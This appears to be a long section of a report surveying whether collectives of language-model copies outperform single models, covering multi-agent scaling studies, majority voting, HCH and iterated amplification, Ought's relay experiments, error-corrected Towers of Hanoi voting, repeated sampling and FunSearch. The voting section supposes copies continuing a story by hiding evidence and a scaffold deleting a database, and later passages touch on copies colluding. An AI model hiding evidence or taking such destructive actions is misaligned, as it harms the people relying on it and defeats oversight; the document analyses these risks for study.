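In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model discuss a question in turn for three rounds. Each copy read everything said so far, and after the last round the first copy wrote the final answer. As copies were added, accuracy fell for the small Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, while for the large ones it typically rose to a peak and then declined.

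Adding copies also lengthened the transcripts, so the researchers repeated the test with filler text that kept the length constant. On abstract algebra, the large Qwen model scored 61% with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. This suggests length alone doesn't explain the decline. But each subject had only 17 questions, run three times per setting, so the difference between two and four copies is six answers out of 51.

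Transcripts of discussions about one philosophy question give some idea of what goes wrong. Two or three copies stayed on the subject, but with four or five, the discussion filled up with apologies and praise, and some copies began to confuse two concepts from Aristotle. On abstract algebra and difficult competition mathematics, one copy reasoning step by step did at least as well as the best discussion. The final answer didn't come from a vote, so these results are more about discussion than majority voting.

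Other ways of organising a team give very different results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of team, model and benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received outcome-based training. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without a vote. In the other three, they debated, reported to a manager, or did both.

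Teams did best on financial analysis, where a manager raised the average score from 0.35 to 0.63. Several agents could look up filings and news at the same time. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on planning in the game Minecraft, where scores fell from 0.57 to between 0.17 and 0.35. One item took a single agent three steps to make. A managed team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the work. Teams also did slightly worse at fixing software.

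Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The researchers' statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in scores, but it correctly predicted the best form of organisation for 87% of held-out combinations. These results are useful for choosing a scaffold. They give little reason to expect that a better scaffold would turn competent copies into a superhuman collective, although the benchmarks measured ordinary office and software tasks rather than research.

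A large number of agents helps even less without a scaffold. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied MoltBook, a social network with over two million AI agents, most of them running on commercial models with outcome-based training. The researchers posted 2,158 very hard exam questions and waited for other agents to discuss them. The discussions reached the right answer 0.14% of the time, compared with 7.0% for GPT-5.2 and 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone.

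The main reason was that 98.4% of the posts got no comments. In a simpler test, the facts needed to solve an arithmetic problem were spread over several comments. Only 10 of 103 posts got a reply, but 11 of the agents' 12 attempts at a solution were correct. So the agents could combine information but mostly didn't. An ordinary scaffold fixes this by calling each copy and giving it the relevant text, so the result is weak evidence against organised collectives. However, on the 35 exam questions that did get comments, the discussions were right only 8.6% of the time, compared with 14% to 20% for the single models.

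### Was the comparison fair?

A team of copies may beat a single copy only because it uses more computing power. The single copy could have used the same amount to think for longer or try again.

| Study | What it compared | Equal total compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Debate and self-correction, up to 30 copies | No, debate used far more tokens |
| Yang and colleagues | Diverse and identical teams | Yes at equal team size, by number of calls |
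| Li and colleagues | One to eight copies in discussion | No, tokens grew with the square of team size |
| Kim and colleagues | One agent and four kinds of team | Partly: equal cap on iterations, but 58% to 515% coordination overhead |
| *Superminds Test* | An agent society and single models | No |

Unequal compute casts more doubt on a result when the method that used more compute wins than when it loses. If a debate uses many times more tokens than self-correction and does no better, an equal budget would hardly have helped it. Unequal compute also doesn't undermine the finding that two diverse agents match sixteen identical ones, because the diverse team used less compute.

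*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a single agent matched or beat a team on multi-step reasoning questions when both had the same number of tokens for thinking. The paper's own analysis explains why this can happen. A team whose members pass on everything they have read can reproduce whatever a single agent does. If they send shorter messages, the next agent has less clutter to read but may miss something it needs. The weaker the model, the more it gains from the reduced clutter and the less it loses from the missing information. A team's advantage with today's weaker models may therefore shrink as models improve.

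### What voting optimizes

A plain majority vote selects the most popular answer, regardless of whether it is true or whether acting on it would be harmful. By the first of the report's two tests, the vote therefore adds no goal-directed optimization of its own. It also adds no lasting change unless the scaffold saves the result or a developer trains a later model on it.

Voting amplifies whatever the copies already tend to do. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of proposing a harmful action, independently of the others. The chance that at least 6 of 11 propose it is about 4 in 10 billion, so the vote almost always blocks it. But if the 1% comes from rare prompts that lead every copy to propose the action, the vote doesn't block it. And if a prompt reads like a story about a cornered executive, and each copy independently has a 60% chance of continuing it by hiding the evidence, a majority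 of 11 copies will choose to hide it about 75% of the time. The calculation is the same as in Condorcet's example, with a harmful action in place of the correct answer.

The question the copies vote on also matters. When they vote on which of three plans would make the most money, they are choosing by predicted effect, as a single manager comparing the plans would. Voting makes the prediction somewhat more reliable.

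### A conclusion that most members reject

A group can also reach a judgement that most of its members don't hold. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. Under the law, he owes them only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
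| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each judge's own views are consistent. If the court votes on the two premises and applies the law, it orders the defendant to pay, although two of the three judges think he owes nothing. If it votes directly on damages, it finds that he owes nothing, although a majority accepts each of the two premises that together make him liable. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

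Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can turn every possible combination of consistent individual judgements into a complete and consistent set for the group. To stay consistent, a group has to relax at least one of these conditions, for example by letting its votes on the premises override its vote on the conclusion.

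Copies of a model face the same problem when a scaffold has them vote on each step of a long task. Most copies might agree that a database is out of date, and most might agree that nobody uses it, while only a minority believe both and would delete it. If the scaffold holds a separate vote on each premise and deletes the database when both pass, it will delete it anyway. Having the copies also vote directly on whether to delete the database would reveal the conflict but not resolve it.

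List and Pettit treat some organised groups as agents partly because a group's judgements can't simply be inferred from those of its members. But a group can reach a surprising judgement without having a goal. The court isn't trying to make the defendant pay, and it won't look for another way to get the money from him if an appeal overturns the ruling.

### A convention that no copy preferred

Groups of copies can develop preferences in a similarly indirect way. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The game doesn't require the whole group to agree, but groups nearly always settle on one word.

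The researchers used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, all of which had further training after pretraining. For each model, they recorded the probability that it would choose each word in each of the 1,365 possible memory states. They then used these probabilities to simulate large populations, and the simulations agreed closely with direct runs of the models.

An *individual bias* is an agent's preference for one word before the game begins. A *collective bias* is a group's tendency, arising from interaction, to settle on one word. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened an individual bias, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a bias where individuals had none. For the pair "straight" and "gay", individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This reversal is possible because the initial preference only governs an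 agent's first choice. Later choices depend on the agent's memories, and a model may switch towards one word more readily than towards the other.

Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the chance that a group would settle on "African" was 60% in groups of 3, 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100 and practically 100% in groups of 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

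Flint and colleagues call this collective misalignment, by which they mean that the group's choice departs from what its members preferred at the start. They say they don't mean a conflict with human values. The prompt describes a player who wants points and asks the model to predict that player's choices. The player's goal is to match the other player, and either word would serve that goal equally well, so the group's preference for "African" is a by-product.

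A large group may return to its usual word after a small disturbance, but this doesn't show that it has a goal of spreading the word, since a ball with no goal also rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A group with that goal would choose between actions by how well they spread the word, and change its approach when one stopped working. The game gives the group no way to do this. A collective bias can still do damage without a goal, for instance if a thousand copies screening job applications settle on a rule that no single copy would have applied.

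A developer's tests could also fail to detect it. Bertalanič and Fortuna predicted the variety of answers in teams of 30 from teams of 2, 3 and 5, with an average error of about 5% for their main model. But Llama's reversal appeared only in groups of six or more, so a trial with five copies would have missed it.

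## Dividing a task among copies

A scaffold can split a question and give each copy a different part. This might let the group answer questions too big for any single copy, which voting can't do because every copy works on the whole question. Companies divide the work of building an aircraft in the same way, and no single engineer understands the whole aircraft. If each part is small enough for a person to do, a model that imitates people should be able to do it too, even if the finished work is beyond any person. Success depends mostly on whether anyone can split hard research problems into such parts.

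### A person who can consult copies of herself

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised way to divide a task among copies, which he named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Suppose a city asks Ana whether it should build a tram line. She has an hour and a machine that answers each question exactly as she would if she had an hour for it and a machine of the same kind. When she asks what the line would cost, she gets the answer of an Ana who spent her hour on costs alone and could ask her own machine about the price of track.

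HCH forms a tree. If every Ana asks ten questions and the tree stops six levels below the top, it contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 Anas. Together they do more than 500 years of full-time work. If each Ana asks all her questions at once, they could finish in about seven hours, because there are seven levels and each takes about an hour.

The machine doesn't exist, but a language model can approximate it. At each point in the tree, the scaffold has a copy predict what Ana would write, then passes any questions she would ask to further copies. Each copy only has to predict a short piece of one person's work, and human text contains many examples of that. Predicting the whole tree's final answer in one step would be much harder, because nobody has written text by working through such a tree.

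The tree has no goals beyond Ana's. If she would compare two routes by their likely effect on traffic, the copies that imitate her will too.

### Training a model to reproduce the team

Each extra level multiplies the computation the tree needs by ten. Iterated amplification avoids this growth by training a model to give the team's answer directly. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested it on small problems. Their procedure has a human H, a model X and four processes that run at the same time.

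1. H receives a question and breaks it into subquestions. Copies of X answer them, and H combines the answers.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X learns to predict those final answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

At first X answers randomly, so H can only answer the easiest questions. X learns those answers, which lets H and X together answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too.

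In one test problem, a fixed shuffle rearranges 64 items, and the task is to find where an item ends up after a given number of shuffles. To find its position after eight shuffles, the team asks X where the item is after four, then asks where an item starting from there would be after four more. Once X can answer questions about eight shuffles in one step, the team can answer questions about sixteen the same way.

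The model, X, learned five problems of this kind almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, with about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to break questions down, whereas training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written program stood in for the human, H, and the researchers chose problems with a known decomposition. The experiment shows that the training loop can work, but it doesn't test whether people can break research into smaller questions.

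*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name *imitative amplification* for the version in which the model only learns to imitate the team and is not rewarded for results. After the first round, the model is no longer imitation-trained in the strict sense, because it learns from what the team wrote. It may also reach its answers by a completely different method from the team's, in which case the readable record of questions and answers no longer explains what the model does. Christiano and colleagues also suspected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the team's judgements and training the model to maximise it, which would be outcome-based training.

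The method assumes that a human can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. The team doesn't need to be efficient, because ten copies that do only 10% better than one still give X something to learn, provided training preserves some of the gain. In the experiments, X was always less accurate than the team it imitated.

Christiano and colleagues give comparing two transit designs as an example of a realistic task. H could ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and copies of X could break each of these down further. H would still have to decide how much a shorter journey is worth compared with a lower fare. They hope that X learns these value judgements along with the skill.

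### What the complexity results assume

Some theoretical results about complexity classes seem to show that HCH is enormously powerful. These classes group problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. P contains problems that take polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of size n. EXP also includes problems that may take exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps. R contains every yes-or-no problem that an algorithm can solve, however long it takes.

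According to *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a model that perfectly imitates a person who can solve the problems in P can solve only those problems. With imitative amplification, the same person can consult a tree of copies and solve every problem in EXP. If the copies can also pass each other pointers to records too large for any of them to read in full, they can solve every problem in R.

In the proof for EXP, the people simulate a computer running a program with far too many steps for anyone to follow. To find out what the computer does at step i, a person asks about its state at step i − 1 and the contents of its memory at and beside its current position, then looks up the rule for what happens next. Each of the people she asked does the same for the step before, down to step 0, where the answer is the program's starting state. The questions stay short because a step number as large as 2ⁿ has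 only about n binary digits.

Each person in the tree does at most a small lookup, but simulating just 1,000 steps would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ people (about 10³⁰¹) unless they reused each other's answers. The proof assumes that everyone solves their part without error and that training has produced a perfect model. It doesn't show that a person could check the final answer.

Real people don't fit the assumptions well. Multiplying a trillion numbers is in P, but nobody could do it by hand. The more serious problem for research is that the proof gives the people a procedure to follow, which researchers usually don't have. A computer that has stored a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can easily print it, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to find one.

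The results also create a difficulty for safety. If no machine people can build would reach the perfect endpoint, arguments that HCH is safe there may not apply to real systems. Defenders of these schemes accept this and say they need further guarantees that hold for imperfect models.

### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought, a research non-profit, tested a similar idea with people. Its *factored cognition* hypothesis was that people can solve complex problems by breaking them into parts that someone can solve without knowing the wider context.

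In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment in which 103 programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes to read a shared document of notes, improve the code and leave instructions for the next player, who had not seen the problem before. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve one. Between September and November 2018, the players started 40 problems and solved four.

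The 41 players in the longest relay had nearly seven hours between them. They made a lot of progress, but one line of their code mishandled the first digit of a number, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. On another problem, the answer was counted as wrong because it was off by about one part in a hundred million.

A participant recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and using the whole ten minutes to read it. Work went best when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began to label their notes so others could tell what to skip.

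The result, four out of 40, is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. The players worked for 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range one person would have needed. Only 25 of the relays had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans didn't rigorously compare the relays with people working alone, and they think experienced players might have developed better strategies. They conclude only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

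Copies of a language model would have some advantages, because they can read ten pages in seconds and a developer can give them all the same rules for taking notes. But reading quickly wouldn't necessarily have helped anyone find the bug, and it is also unclear how a collective working in short shifts would learn new concepts.

In 2019 Ought moved from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of an expert's work. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* describes an experiment in which the researchers wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants caught some invalid arguments by finding implausible steps, but they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, even in arguments with one to five steps.

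Disagreement of that kind gets worse as arguments get longer. If people have an independent 80% chance of judging each step correctly, they judge every step of a five-step argument correctly only 33% of the time. One reader thought Ought's experiments looked inconclusive. A defender replied that Ought had deliberately picked hard cases, where success would have supported a case for safety but failure wouldn't have ruled out the whole approach.

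### Would copies make a better bureaucracy?

Companies and governments already divide large tasks among many people, an approach alignment researchers call *problem factorization*. These organizations' problems tend to get worse as they grow, and critics of the approach think collectives of copies will have the same problems.

Critics point out that a group can always match its best member by letting that member do everything. A fair test of factorization must therefore prevent any one member from doing a large part of the work. Some jobs divide well, such as those on assembly lines, but a research project may contain one step that doesn't, and that could be enough to stop it. Large organisations also find it hard to tell which part caused a success or failure. The critics doubt that honesty and shared goals would remove this difficulty, because tracing the cause takes detailed work even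 when everyone cooperates.

Defenders reply that copies differ from employees in several ways.

- Employees have careers and interests of their own, whereas a copy could simply try to do its task.
- A company has to train every employee in its procedures. A developer can design a very elaborate procedure once and use it for every copy.
- A hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate a team of 2¹⁰⁰ members, or about 10³⁰. A team of that size might use strategies that no human organisation could.

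The critics accept the second point, though they think developers should first test such procedures on people. They reject the third because larger bureaucracies usually have larger problems, and nobody has given a good reason to expect that trend to reverse.

The first point is weaker for pure imitators than for other models. A base model that plays a department head will write what department heads write, which may include memos that are vague or blame other departments. Developers could train these habits out, but using human ratings to do so would reward the model for winning approval.

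The two sides agree about small teams. A defender imagined that a team of copies of himself would do far better than he could alone, once they had time to practise a procedure. A critic expected the same of his own copies, mainly because they wouldn't use very many copies. Before the relay experiment, the defender had predicted that a hard problem would take more than 50 times as long by relay, so the experiment's poor result didn't change his view.

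*Bureaucracy of AIs* recommends organising AIs into a bureaucracy as nearly the only approach to alignment that is ready to use today. No single AI in the proposal is superhuman. Some AIs compete to write plans, others compete to explain to people how dangerous the plans are, and people decide which plans to approve.

One objection is that no committee of average people could do what the mathematician John von Neumann did, and a committee of von Neumanns might likewise not equal one mathematician as far above him as he was above average. One reply is that, although adding members scales badly, adding time does not. On this view, a hundred people, each with the ability of about one person in three million, might solve the alignment problem in 1,000 years even if the group never matched a greater genius than its individual members.

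This argument applies better to people than to copies of a language model. People get better at a problem by working on it for years, but a copy that starts again with an empty context improves only if the scaffold gives it good notes. The argument also assumes that the copies are as able as exceptional people, and the chess model trained on games by top players got hardly any stronger.

### A million moves without an error

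Dividing a task makes each part easier but creates more chances for error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how a scaffold can control errors in a very simple task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for twenty disks.

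In earlier experiments, reasoning models usually solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added. With twenty disks, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would make about a thousand mistakes on average, and the probability of making none is 0.999^1,048,575, or about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to separate copies and had them vote. The scaffold keeps asking new copies for the same move until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose every copy is right with probability p, the others all give the same wrong answer, and their errors are independent. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k. Switching every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer ahead by k, and the original sequence is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ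 times as likely as the switched one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so

P(wrong move) = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ) ≈ ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ.

The approximation is good when p is close to 1. For p = 0.99, the results are as follows.

| Required lead k | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
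| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |
| 5 | about 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead allows the task to be about 99 times longer with the same chance of success. Voting also takes few answers per move. With a required lead of four votes (k = 4), a move takes about 4.1 answers on average, or about 4.3 million for the whole puzzle.

The method works only if the pieces are small. Two copies will rarely produce the same long series of moves, so the scaffold has to query many more copies before any answer gets ahead. By the paper's formula, at p = 0.99, the total computation roughly doubles or triples if each copy handles 100 moves at a time, and increases by a factor of more than ten thousand if each handles 1,000.

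The full run used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without writing long reasoning first, though it was trained further after pretraining. In short responses, it made a mistake on roughly one move in a thousand. Every prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. With k = 3, the collective made every move correctly.

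The calculation assumes that the chance of error is the same on every move and that copies make errors independently. In a preliminary test, GPT-4.1-mini answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and got no move wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

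To reduce errors shared across copies, the scaffold discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both were signs that a copy's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

A single hard step can make the whole method fail, because voting makes an error more likely on any step where most copies give the same wrong answer. In research, the steps most people get wrong are often the most important.

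The researchers also supplied both the strategy and the division into moves, so the experiment did not test the hardest part of most projects. Anyone with the strategy could write a short program to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to separate *execution* (following a plan reliably) from *insight* (coming up with one). They have also built an early version of a system in which some copies propose how to split a task and others vote on the proposals. It gave promising results at multiplying large numbers, a task with a well-known method.

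They argue that small steps also help with safety, since each copy sees little of the world, people can check each step, and copies that work independently would find it hard to collude. This seems right for the puzzle, but a plan can be harmful even if every step passes its check, and a copy that sees only its own step can't tell whether the plan is.

### What a scaffold can compute that its model cannot

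Besides improving reliability, a scaffold can solve problems that its model cannot solve in a single attempt, even if the model never makes a mistake. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) show this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*.

One example is finding a route through a network of one-way streets. The model only answers whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. The scaffold keeps a list of junctions reachable from the start, queries the model about streets leading from them, and adds new junctions until it finds the destination or finds no more. For N junctions, this takes at most N² queries and memory proportional to N.

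A single model that receives the whole map has a harder job, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and the number of sequential steps it can do in a single pass doesn't grow with the map. The problems that such a network can solve at every size fall within a class called TC⁰. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that route-finding is outside this class. If they are right, no fixed transformer can find routes on maps of every size, even if it writes a chain of reasoning whose length grows only with the logarithm of the map's size.

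The theorem doesn't apply to models that write longer reasoning. It also doesn't show that a collective can do anything people can't, because a person with a pencil could carry out the same search. In this example, the search program does all the problem-solving, and the model only looks up streets.

Gai and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to do without the scaffold. They trained small transformers from scratch on correct solutions to bracket-matching problems and Sokoban puzzles, without any reward. The transformers did better inside a search scaffold than on their own. A model of the same size trained on records of the search never caught up with the scaffolded one, even with more records or more training, but larger models did. In a separate test on arithmetic problems that took 20 steps, a network trained to write out at least 19 of the steps matched the scaffold.

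They found a similar pattern with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on competition mathematics. The model isn't a pure imitator, because its developer trained it further on the outputs of larger models that had learned partly from rewards. Some copies solved a problem independently, others read several solutions and wrote a new one, and a final copy combined the results. One copy alone was right about 31% of the time, and this tree of 85 calls was right 43.6%.

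The researchers then trained the same model on the tree's transcripts that ended in a correct answer. Its accuracy levelled off at about 36%. A model a little over twice the size, with 4 billion parameters, did better than the tree after the same training. So coordination improved accuracy, but a larger model trained on the tree's transcripts could match the improvement.

The improvement may be smaller for models that are already good at the task. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to write proofs from a much larger model's solutions and then through reinforcement learning. Trees of up to seven calls gave it no clear improvement. A tree of 40 calls did help, but its transcript would have been more than five times the length limit the researchers had considered for training.

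These results are a problem for iterated amplification, which relies on a model learning to do alone what a team of its copies can do. If a model of the same size can't learn to do the team's work, each round may need a larger model or longer reasoning. The results are consistent with the 2018 experiments, which included finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, because the theorem only rules out a fixed model handling networks of every size. Such a model can still learn to handle networks up to some size.

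Scaffolds for real mathematical research can also be quite simple. Gai and colleagues cite an early system that reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and Aletheia, a 2026 system for autonomous mathematical research. Both keep a set of candidate solutions, develop them, and use verification to discard the bad ones. Both run on models with outcome-based training. It is hard to tell how much of their success comes from dividing the work, since they also check their candidates.

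## Generating many candidates and testing them

Checking candidates can help a collective even if nobody divides up the task. A selection loop can keep a correct answer that only one copy in a thousand finds, as long as the evaluator recognises it. In an *evolutionary* loop, the scaffold also puts the best candidates into the next prompts as examples, so later copies can improve on them.

### How many attempts does it take?

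If each attempt has an independent probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 attempts and over 99% in 5,000. Coverage is the average of this chance over a set of problems. Because p varies a lot between problems, coverage usually keeps rising slowly over a huge range of attempts, k. A problem that a model solves once in a million attempts needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of success.

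*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny base model, went from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics.

Some of the mathematics gain may be luck, because the scoring checked only the final answer. The researchers read 105 correct solutions that a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave to easier problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, but they didn't check Pythia's solutions. Guessing can't explain the programming result, since a program has to pass a set of tests. However, all eight Pythia models failed every programming problem in 10,000 attempts, probably because they had seen little code in training,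 and more attempts don't help much if a model lacks the basic knowledge.

The most practical result came from fixing real software bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which had further training after pretraining, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

### Can sampling replace outcome-based training?

If a base model can already produce the right answer and a test can identify it, developers might not need to train the model on outcomes. In 2025, researchers began to debate how much this training adds.

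Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

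This can happen if training makes a model more reliable on some problems and worse on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first half the time and the second practically never. Its average score with one attempt rises from 1% to 25%. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

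The researchers also checked whether correct answers were lucky guesses. The base model got 25 of the hardest problems in a school mathematics set right at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution had correct reasoning. The trained model did about the same, with 23 out of 25. The programming comparison started from models that already had further training, so it is weaker evidence about models trained only to imitate.

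In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the benefit of reinforcement learning without training or an evaluator. Their method, *power sampling*, favours answers whose overall probability under the base model is high. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α, usually 4, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Low-temperature sampling does this one token at a time, which can produce a different distribution over answers.

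For example, suppose a model has a 40% chance of writing a solution that starts with step A, and a 30% chance of writing each of two solutions that start with step B. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so it picks A 16% of the time. Power sampling weights B by 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ instead, so it picks A 61% of the time.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the scaffold approximates this distribution. It writes a draft, rewrites it from a random point onwards, and uses the two versions' likelihoods to decide which to keep. Repeating these steps used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A later method, *Power-SMC* (2026), is 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

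With the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems was as follows.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% |

On programming problems, which the reinforcement learning hadn't covered, power sampling did slightly better than the trained model. Like a majority vote, it adds no goal-directed optimization.

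Power sampling did less well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students. Reinforcement learning raised the model's single-attempt accuracy from 10% to about 19%, but power sampling gave no consistent improvement. With power sampling, long answers more often became repetitive or stopped without reaching a conclusion.

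Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from a few token choices. The researchers let the base model write an answer, but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered about 90% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain. A scaffold could add that word without any training, although the researchers knew to try it only because they had a trained model to copy. Rules that inserted "Wait" at particular kinds of places made the answers much worse. The trained model seems to have learned when to reconsider, which is harder to put into a rule.

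At 256 attempts, the base and trained models still had about the same coverage, at 61.6% and 61.4%. The mixture of the two reached 67.5%, so the trained model's choices were useful even though its own coverage was no higher than the base model's.

Other researchers reply that reinforcement learning can add abilities if developers do it differently or for longer. ProRL, a 2025 paper, claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that its trained models were more accurate than the base models at both 1 and 256 attempts. Its method finds problems near the limit of what a model can solve, then adds guidance from a teacher before reinforcement learning. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had found that a model could learn new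 kinds of reasoning from a stronger one.

The argument is partly about what counts as a new ability. A model that gives every possible text some probability would write any solution given enough attempts. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in a hundred, it has made the task practical, even if the model could already have written the solution. Tests with 256 or 1,024 attempts can't distinguish a one-in-a-billion solution from one that the model could never write.

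When a collective has a reliable test and can make hundreds of attempts per problem, base models currently look like a reasonable substitute for trained copies on this kind of mathematics. They are a worse substitute on long tasks that nobody can test until the end. If a trained copy is twice as likely as a base model to get each of ten steps right, it is about a thousand times as likely to get all ten right.

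### FunSearch and the cap-set problem

Testing intermediate results can make a long search much easier. Suppose a good program needs 20 improvements, and a copy finds each improvement in 1 of every 100 attempts on average. The chance of finding all 20 in a single attempt is 1 in 10⁴⁰. But if each improvement raises the score and the scaffold keeps it, the search takes about 2,000 attempts on average.

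FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, used an evolutionary loop like this to find new mathematical results. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the *cap-set problem* in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists form a line. Three lists form a line if, at every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n, and mathematicians know the exact answer only up to n = 6.

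People wrote a short program that goes through the lists one by one and adds each list that doesn't complete a line. The order matters a great deal, and a *priority function* sets it by giving each list a score. The language model only had to write this function.

1. The scaffold picked two functions from a database, favouring those with high scores, and put them in a prompt with the worse one first.
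2. It added the heading of a third function, and the model wrote the rest.
3. The evaluator ran the new function and counted the lists in the resulting cap set.
4. If the function worked, the scaffold saved it in the database with its score.

The scaffold divided the database into separate populations, called islands, to keep the search from settling on one mediocre idea. Every four hours it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a good function from a surviving island.

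For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, when the largest previously known had 496. Each run used about a million samples, and only four of 140 runs found it. Anyone can check the finished set for lines, so the evaluator didn't need to judge whether a function was elegant or sensible.

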